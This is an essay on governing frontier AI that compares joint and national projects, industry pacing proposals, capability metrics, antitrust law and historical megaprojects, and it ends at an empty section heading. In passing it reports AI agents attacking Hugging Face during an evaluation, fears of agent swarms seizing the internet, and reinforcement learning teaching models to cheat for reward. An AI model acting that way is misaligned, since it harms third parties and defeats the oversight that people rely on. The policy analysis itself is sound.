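ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows the risk of dividing construction as well as costs among a project's members. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States contribute mostly components rather than cash, because each wants its own industry to learn the technology. Several members may make parts of the same system, as Europe and South Korea did with the steel sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel. The edges of the first sectors were too inaccurate to weld together as planned, so the central organisation had to arrange long repairs.

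When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research would begin in 2034 and the machine would run on full fusion fuel in 2039. Official cost estimates have passed €20 billion. The division of work explains only part of the delays and higher costs, since nobody had built such a machine before and the pandemic also slowed the project. Still, a frontier AI developer that was 18 years late would have missed every generation of models so far.

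A joint AI project would have some advantages over ITER. Data centres consist of thousands of identical units that members can buy from the same few suppliers, so members wouldn't have to fit together parts from seven industries. They would still be tempted to share out the work. Petropoulos and colleagues want a central site for sensitive research but would spread other programmes and computing hubs across Europe, partly so that more countries benefit. Belfield prefers one location. He cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train when its developers distributed the work, and he thinks scattered sites would be harder to guard and inspect.

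The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for the stricter designs, and it failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards. It would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules could not use a Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

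Within days the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls. Moscow feared that the authority would have a pro-American majority, did not want inspectors on its territory, and already had a secret bomb programme. The United States would not disarm on a promise alone. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

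Brundage accepts that his proposal could fail in the same way, but he points to some differences. AI began in companies rather than in an army, and his project would cover only the frontier, not the whole technology. The supply chain is also narrower than the one for nuclear weapons. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed to produce the most advanced chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a small budget.

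A narrow supply chain makes cheating harder, but it does not determine which country must make the first concession. The MIRI draft handles this better than the Baruch Plan, because the United States and China would stop training at the same time and neither could outvote the other on a council of two. But American companies would presumably keep using their existing models, which are better than China's. China would have to accept second place for the length of the halt, and the United States would have to give up the chance of a larger lead. The draft relies on verification to give both countries enough trust to accept these terms.

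### Inspection first, or joint building first?

Many people who fear catastrophic AI think a joint project is the wrong first step. They say the politically realistic "CERN for AI" would be one more laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. A merger of all the leading developers would help, but is much less likely to happen. They therefore want governments to agree on forbidden uses and capabilities now and set up an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA. Inspections don't require companies to merge, and can build the confidence that a joint project would later need.

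Nuclear history supports their view. Belfield notes that President Eisenhower originally proposed an international bank to hold nuclear material for everyone. The negotiations instead produced the IAEA, which mainly inspects material that states keep for themselves.

Brundage replies in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. IAEA inspectors worked in Iran for years, but Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors can report what a country has and whether anything is missing, but they can't remove its reasons for wanting the technology or its rivals' reasons for fearing it. A joint project might remove some of those reasons by giving members a share in the results and less need for programmes of their own.

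The joint project and the agency could also support each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes a joint project that trains the frontier models and an agency that supervises how it shares them. Belfield puts the agency before the joint project, so he largely accepts the objection about order. The stricter designs depend on inspection even more, because a sole right to train has little effect if nobody can find an unlicensed cluster. Inspection looks like the better first step, unless AI advances so fast that there is time for only one of the two.

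### Countries cut off from American models

Since June 2026, some of the interest in joint projects has been driven more by concern about access than about safety. Leicht (2026) wrote *The Moonshot* just after the US government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, for domestic reasons. As a side effect, allied countries lost access. He argues that if frontier models determine economic and military power, and Washington can withdraw them without considering its allies, a country that wants to be sovereign needs its own frontier model.

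Leicht wants a coalition because no middle-sized country could pay for such a project or withstand American pressure alone. He sees the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, although they have much to offer, because they rely on the United States for their security. Washington could tempt members away one by one with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot easily take back.

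His doubts about Japan and South Korea weaken a threat that Belfield relied on. Belfield thought allies could bargain their way into an American project because they might otherwise build their own, using the chip industries of the Netherlands and East Asia. Without East Asia, that alternative is much less credible. The shutdown also makes Belfield's partnership less attractive to allies, since they would help pay for models that the US government could still switch off.

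A middle-power project would do nothing to slow the race, and Leicht does not claim it would. He still thinks allies do best by bargaining for access and making themselves useful to American industry. He expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others to take it as proof that the plan could never work.

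## The case for separate companies under common limits

Many people who reject a national project also doubt that a joint one will ever exist. They would leave frontier AI to the companies that build it now, but they disagree about what limits those companies should accept. Some want little beyond ordinary law. Others want every developer to follow the same limits on how fast its models improve. Since September 2026, this group has included the heads of several leading developers.

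### Free competition

Adam Thierer made the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 during the debate over government stakes in AI companies. He calls outright state ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation, and he rejects both. The free-market argument, which draws heavily on Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge, is that rival firms try out different ideas and customers show which ones work. If the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support.

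Thierer also appeals to the history of communications technology, which is more mixed than he suggests. The US government ran the country's telephone system for a year from August 1918, raised charges and then handed it back. But the Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

He accepts some rules, preferably taxes and regulations that apply to every industry. Such rules may not be enough for the worst risks. Customers pay for a model's usefulness, while a cyberattack it carries out mostly harms strangers, so competition can reward a company for taking risks with other people's safety. Courts can make the company pay afterwards, but only up to what it owns.

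Matt Chessen, of the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, object to a Manhattan Project for a different reason. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that secret military development would make the public suspicious of AGI. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so a country would gain most by using it widely, but people adopt only technologies they trust. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb. The example is weaker than they make it sound, because high construction costs also held nuclear power back.

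They also think a Manhattan Project would start a race to build power stations and data centres, which China might win. Instead they propose a federal programme on the scale of Apollo, which they put at about $100 billion a year in today's economy. That is only about a seventh of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest in 2026. The programme would pay for AI education, advice for small businesses, safety research, electricity and technical approaches that companies neglect. It resembles Apollo only loosely, since Apollo had one goal and a deadline, while this programme has seven objectives and would leave the developers' own plans alone.

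### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, bases his proposal on the ordinary public company. In his main example, a single American corporation leads the development of AGI, and anyone in the world can buy its shares. Pension funds, charities and foreign governments would invest too. He would welcome investment even from rival powers, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and the company might sell those only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

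The American government would keep its regulatory powers. It could vet staff, ban an unsafe product or stop work on more advanced models until the company met a safety standard. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company might also put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its promise. This would protect the owners but probably make the model weights harder to guard.

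Bostrom doesn't say whether one such company would be better than several. To help a single company, the government might restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. The company's board of directors would then centrally plan frontier AI. With several companies, the model is close to what already exists, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 brought the current arrangement a little closer to it.

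He gives three main reasons for preferring this to nationalisation. Property law is old and well tested, so it may be more robust than an institution designed in a hurry for AGI. Shareholders around the world would have a financial interest in protecting the company, and rival states might be less inclined to race against a company they partly owned. The arrangement also needs no new treaty, so governments could adopt it quickly.

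Bostrom also argues that separate companies would be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so if they owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for world stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so than the national project.

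The comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom's illustrative share classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders hold 1 per cent of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founders have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the other owners, or 91 per cent of the total. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widespread, but founders have usually preferred to keep control.

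### How the companies came to ask for limits

Bostrom leaves safety rules largely to governments, but during 2026 the companies began to propose some themselves. By mid-July Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a call for regulation, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted, and Washington had twice restricted or delayed access to a frontier model. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that two weeks later employees of the leading developers appealed for a slower pace.

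Amodei (2026) made the most detailed argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

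Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify them.

Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the plan, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Beijing called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

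On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives its wording. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies will meet regularly to update their standards.

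Trump called the document "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't name the auditors or specify what they must test, and it sets no limit on pace, which was the main point of Amodei's essay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

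Two proposals on 30 November tried to supply one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would set the limits through a law that applies only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block the training, the internal use or a public release. The company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.

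In the other proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what the model does.

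| | Joint Commitment | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary promise | Shared industry standards | Federal law |
| Limit on pace | None | Capability thresholds that rise over time | Capability thresholds, plus a wait of 60–90 days |
| Who checks | An auditor for each company | Not specified | Public agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside each company |
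| If a company breaks the rule | No penalty | Not specified | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |

### Perplexity as a speedometer

A limit on capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The test uses only the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. For a passage of n words:

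perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a short test probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The cube root of their product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a guess among four equally likely words. A better model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Because lower is better, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. For example, no company could go below 2 on an agreed set of texts until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

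Comparing companies is harder than this example suggests because models process text in fragments, and each developer divides words differently. Suppose a rival's model splits the same three words into six pieces and also gives the passage a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity per piece is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, so it looks twice as good even though both models predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character would solve this particular problem.

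Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking while barely changing how well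 it predicts text, so a company could stay within the limit while making its model more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat when cheating earns the reward, so the limit might make some alignment problems worse.

OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, so these objections don't defeat the whole proposal. Amodei would rather have a qualified agency set thresholds for capability itself, but he suggests no values, so his version is no closer to being usable. A limit on compute would be easier to write, but Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would have missed them. A much lower limit, like MIRI's, would cover them but also many weaker models.

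### Can rivals keep to a limit?

Even with a good measure, American companies might not be free to agree on a limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have given little weight to safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. AI companies would be delaying a hazard, not a remedy like the carmakers' equipment, but a promise not to train a better model before a certain date would still restrict what customers could buy.

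Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Congress could require a limit or exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already offers narrower protection, a defence against antitrust claims for companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law, and each can slow down on its own. Agreeing on how to test a model carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on when to train one. The Joint Commitment is mostly about controls and audits, so it probably raises few antitrust problems.

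A lawful agreement could still fail because each company has a reason to cheat. If everyone slows down, each company keeps its place and faces less danger. But a company that secretly continues while the others slow down could gain a lead worth billions of dollars, so each also has a reason to suspect the others. OpenAI complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet comparable standards.

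Evaluators inside the companies would help with this by giving rivals some confidence that a promised delay was real. Monitoring is also easier because only a few American developers are at the frontier. But an evaluator who discovers a secret training run can only report it. Somebody else has to penalize the company, and under a voluntary agreement the only certain response is for the other companies to start racing again. Economists usually recommend a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, which is hard to arrange without a government.

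The Federal Trade Commission may already be able to penalise a developer that breaks its public promises, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. Londono (2026) raises this possibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a generally favourable assessment from the Cato Institute. The risk of enforcement would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

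The checks may be weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a reluctant company to game. He adds that the companies have not given their evaluators full employee-like access, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Bank supervisors see confidential information, but they have legal powers and duties that evaluators invited by a company lack.

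### Could the leaders simply slow down?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that the leading companies could slow down without being asked. This is a reasonable challenge to executives who warn about the speed of AI development while their own companies set much of the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic can both answer that they have slowed down a little.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic says no security incident prompted the delay. It has moved more than 100 employees to alignment and security work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported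 that it has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later ones more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent after the announcement, although a single day's price is weak evidence about the cost of caution.

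The 14-day wait is the easiest of these measures to criticise. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds it almost laughably short. He supposes that once AI really starts to improve itself, six more generations of Claude might lead to an extremely powerful system. Under Anthropic's own rule, six waits would add up to 84 days, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment. The legal minimum Amodei proposes would come close, with a total of 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Even that figure is a maximum, since older models could continue the research during each wait.

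Anthropic accepts a wait of two weeks on its own and asks for a wait of two or three months if its rivals have to wait as well. The gap between those two numbers is the best reply to Sacks. A company could exaggerate how much competition constrains it, and we might expect a business that believed its own worst warnings to give up more. Still, a leader that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead while its rivals kept competing.

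Amodei expects legislation to take time, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He does not think these are enough, and compares AI to aviation and medicines, where companies must obey safety rules whether or not they agree.

### The bills before Congress

On 4 December 2026, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which matches Amodei's wish for federal rules to set a minimum.

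- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

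Schiff's requirement is the clearest example of government approval of models, but it applies at release, and some dangers arise earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The bill's separate power to block dangerous models would have to cover these cases. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit growth is closer to what Amodei asked for. It would give an official some of the authority the head of the Manhattan Project had to delay work.

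Critics attack the idea of such a regulator from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare small firms at first, but a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders think a slower pace is not enough, and have a separate bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

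Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. That delay is at least twice the estimated American lead over China, and longer than Amodei thinks it might take before a swarm of agents could seize much of the internet.

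## Can a plan be written when the end point is unknown?

A national or joint project would put one authority in charge of reaching a goal that nobody has reached before. According to Lenfle and Loch's *Lost Roots*, the founding projects of the 1940s and 1950s, including the Manhattan Project, also began with missions beyond what was then possible, and their managers had to find solutions as they went. Planning in fixed phases became the standard only in the 1960s, under the Defense Department and NASA. Yet people who favour a national or joint AI project often assume that the Manhattan Project shows how to run one. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, writes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that private firms helped with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but the government "meticulously planned, scheduled, and coordinated" them.

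### How the Manhattan Project changed its plan

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) follows the main decisions of the Manhattan Project in order. An atomic bomb needed one of two materials, uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium, and engineers could separate it only by its very slightly lower mass. Plutonium was easier to separate, but reactors had to make it first, and chemists knew almost nothing about it.

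In May 1942 the programme had five candidate methods for producing these materials. James Conant, one of its scientific leaders, advised against dropping any. All five looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make one six months or a year slower than another, so an early choice could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

In October General Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew how much material each bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, but they told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. By November he and his colleagues had decided to skip the pilot phase and go straight from research to full-size factories. Fermi's team did not achieve the first chain reaction until December. DuPont did build a small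 test reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but it designed the big plutonium reactors for Hanford, Washington, at the same time.

This hasty approach nearly failed. By the spring of 1944, neither of the two big plants was enriching uranium well enough. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer's scientists had put most of their effort into a "gun" design, which fires one piece of material into another. Then the test reactor's first plutonium arrived, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. In a gun, the plutonium would start reacting before the pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The gun design could still work with uranium, but the project didn't have enough of it, and it had no workable design for a plutonium bomb.

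Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on a second design, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. He reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks. He still wanted staff to be able to restart work on the plutonium gun within a month, in case the new measurements were wrong.

The uranium problem had a less obvious solution. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested thermal diffusion, which the leaders had earlier set aside and which could enrich uranium only slightly. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to use the formerly rival methods in sequence, passing uranium through thermal diffusion (the S-50 plant), then gaseous diffusion (K-25), then electromagnetic separation (Y-12). Los Alamos settled the implosion design only at the end of February 1945, less than five months before the first test.

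Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, shows where the money went.

| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 26% |
| Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 24% |
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 1% |
| Test reactor at Oak Ridge | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 8% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
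| Everything else, including aircraft | 12% |

Half the budget went on two uranium plants that had started as competitors. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, so with hindsight Groves could have saved most of the money by backing plutonium alone. But in July 1944 some of his scientists doubted that implosion, which the plutonium bomb needed, was possible. The S-50 plant cost about 1 per cent of the total, and Lenfle thinks the decision to combine it with the other plants very probably saved the uranium bomb.

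Trying many methods did not guarantee finding the best one. The leaders abandoned the centrifuge after practical problems. Small teams made it work after the war with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates that the centrifuge is about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. The American engineers had committed too early to one basic design and then only adjusted that design.

The Manhattan Project had a plan, but its leaders kept rewriting the tasks in it. They could do this because they knew about all the work and could move people and money. Rival companies that guard their secrets cannot easily do the same for one another. They can try several methods at once without a central authority, but combining those methods is harder, and this difficulty is probably the strongest technical argument for a central authority.

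Whether methods can be combined also depends on the technology. Each uranium plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium, so engineers could connect the plants without redesigning them. Nobody can connect half of one company's model to half of another's this way. Developers could still pool training data and research methods, or use one model to generate training material for another. A merged AI project would therefore gain something from combining methods, but perhaps less than Groves did.

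### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

Richard Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommends this kind of duplication when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

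1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.4, one attempt fails 60 per cent of the time. Three attempts all fail about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the chance of at least one success is 78 per cent. With five attempts, that chance is 92 per cent.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example of Nelson's that uses the same probability. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and test, and has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good prototype needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good prototype if it has one and otherwise develops a poor one.

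| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good one | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | 0.64 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | 0.78 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 5 | 0.92 | $104 million | 42 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. If each month of delay costs the air force another $1 million, three is the best number. Researchers at RAND, where Nelson worked, found that the benefit of each additional prototype falls quickly after three or four.

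Scherer points out that Nelson left out a slower option. The air force could build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the first was poor. With up to three tries, the expected cost is $80 million, less than any option in the table, but this approach takes 66 months. Working in parallel saves time, and whether that time is worth the extra money depends on the value of the finished product.

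This assumes that the attempts fail for different reasons. If all the prototypes would fail for the same reason, five attempts have the same 40 per cent chance of success as one. Usually, attempts share some causes of failure but not all. Suppose five teams rely on one assumption that has an even chance of being right, and each team has an 80 per cent chance of success if it is. Each team still has a 40 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 50 per cent, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong.

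### Are the AI companies separate attempts?

Private investors already fund several frontier AI developers in parallel, but how much this protects against one approach failing depends on how different the developers are. Laye's Washington Examiner article traces nearly all the leading research teams back to two organisations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls the result a "monoculture" of systems built around language, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that one dominant design "narrows the search space".

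Researchers have tried to measure this similarity by comparing models' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match.

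But two students who have never met will also make the same mistakes if the exam has trick questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer, and most of the excess similarity between models disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. The paper doesn't conclude that the models are independent, because questions also look hard when they expose a weakness that all the models in the sample share. It can't determine whether difficult questions or shared weaknesses explain the similarity. The same doubt applies to the forecasting result, since an election upset surprises most forecasters, whatever their methods.

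These tests also compare finished models' answers, but a planner needs to know how much the developers' methods differ. Two companies could use different methods and still train models that learn the same common errors from the internet. Their models could also give different answers while relying on the same alignment method, which fails in both once the models become capable enough. It seems reasonable to count the leading developers as more than one attempt but fewer than the number of companies, especially on alignment.

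Economic theory gives a reason to expect this. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show that rivals in a winner-takes-all race tend to choose projects that are too similar. Suppose a company switches to a less common, more expensive method. The chance that at least one company succeeds rises, which benefits society. But part of that benefit goes to its rival, which wins when the uncommon method fails and the common one works. Since the company pays all of the extra cost, it has too little incentive to switch.

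Some companies are trying a different approach. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion for "world models", which learn to predict the results of actions, and other developers are also moving towards them, according to ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). That sum is about 0.14 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest this year.

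A government could correct the imbalance by paying for neglected approaches, without taking over any company. A central project could make the imbalance worse. Scherer warns that when one organisation runs several attempts, it may favour the same broad approach in all of them. If the head of a national project merged the leading laboratories and chose one training method, the country would have more compute behind a single attempt.

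### Polaris, Apollo and Warp Speed

Later American projects had more predictable tasks, and their managers could plan more of the work in advance. The Navy's Polaris programme, which began in the mid-1950s, built the first nuclear missile that a submarine could launch underwater. The government's Operation Warp Speed backed Covid vaccines in 2020.

| | Polaris | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
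| Goal | A nuclear missile for submarines | People on the Moon and safely back before 1970 | 300 million doses of Covid vaccine by January 2021 |
| Test of success | A launch from a submerged submarine | The landing and return | Large clinical trials, then authorisation by the drug regulator |
| Freedom of contractors | Wide within their own part; the Navy controlled how the parts fitted together | Narrow; NASA engineers set specifications and inspected the work | Wide; companies brought their own vaccines |

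Polaris is famous for PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Engineers broke the programme into tasks and estimated an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic time for each. PERT combines them as (optimistic + 4 × likely + pessimistic) / 6, so a task with estimates of 2, 4 and 12 weeks counts as 5 weeks. The longest chain of dependent tasks determines the earliest date the whole programme can finish.

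Chao (2026), in *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation*, credits PERT with speeding up Polaris. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky thought its main use was to impress people. Laufer (2014) quotes his conclusion that it didn't matter whether parts of the management system "functioned or even existed", as long as outsiders believed in it and left the programme alone. Sapolsky's account is more convincing because he studied how the programme's staff worked. Even an accurate PERT chart can only include tasks that somebody has thought of, so a chart drawn up in 1943 could not have listed "replace the plutonium gun".

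*When Project Management Meets Design Theory* makes a similar distinction between the two weapons programmes. The managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while those of the Manhattan Project explored several solutions at once. Apollo was closer to Polaris. The physics was familiar and the Moon's position was predictable. NASA spent more than a year after Kennedy's speech arguing about how to reach the Moon, but once it chose in July 1962 to send a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit, it could divide the remaining work among contractors in great detail.

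Warp Speed is the most useful of these precedents for AI because it worked with competing companies without merging them. Officials backed six vaccines, two of each of three types, and paid to start production before the trials had finished. If a vaccine failed, they would lose the money but not the time. By the end of February 2021 the regulator had authorised three of the six. Deliveries were late, with about 64 million doses by the end of January. The six vaccines were also less independent than they looked, since they all trained the immune system to recognise the same "spike" protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed.

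The regulator, not the companies, set the standard, announcing in advance that a vaccine should cut disease by at least half. Neither the volunteers nor their doctors knew who had received a placebo. These safeguards gave the government a trustworthy way to judge the results, so it could let companies choose their methods.

### The projects that failed

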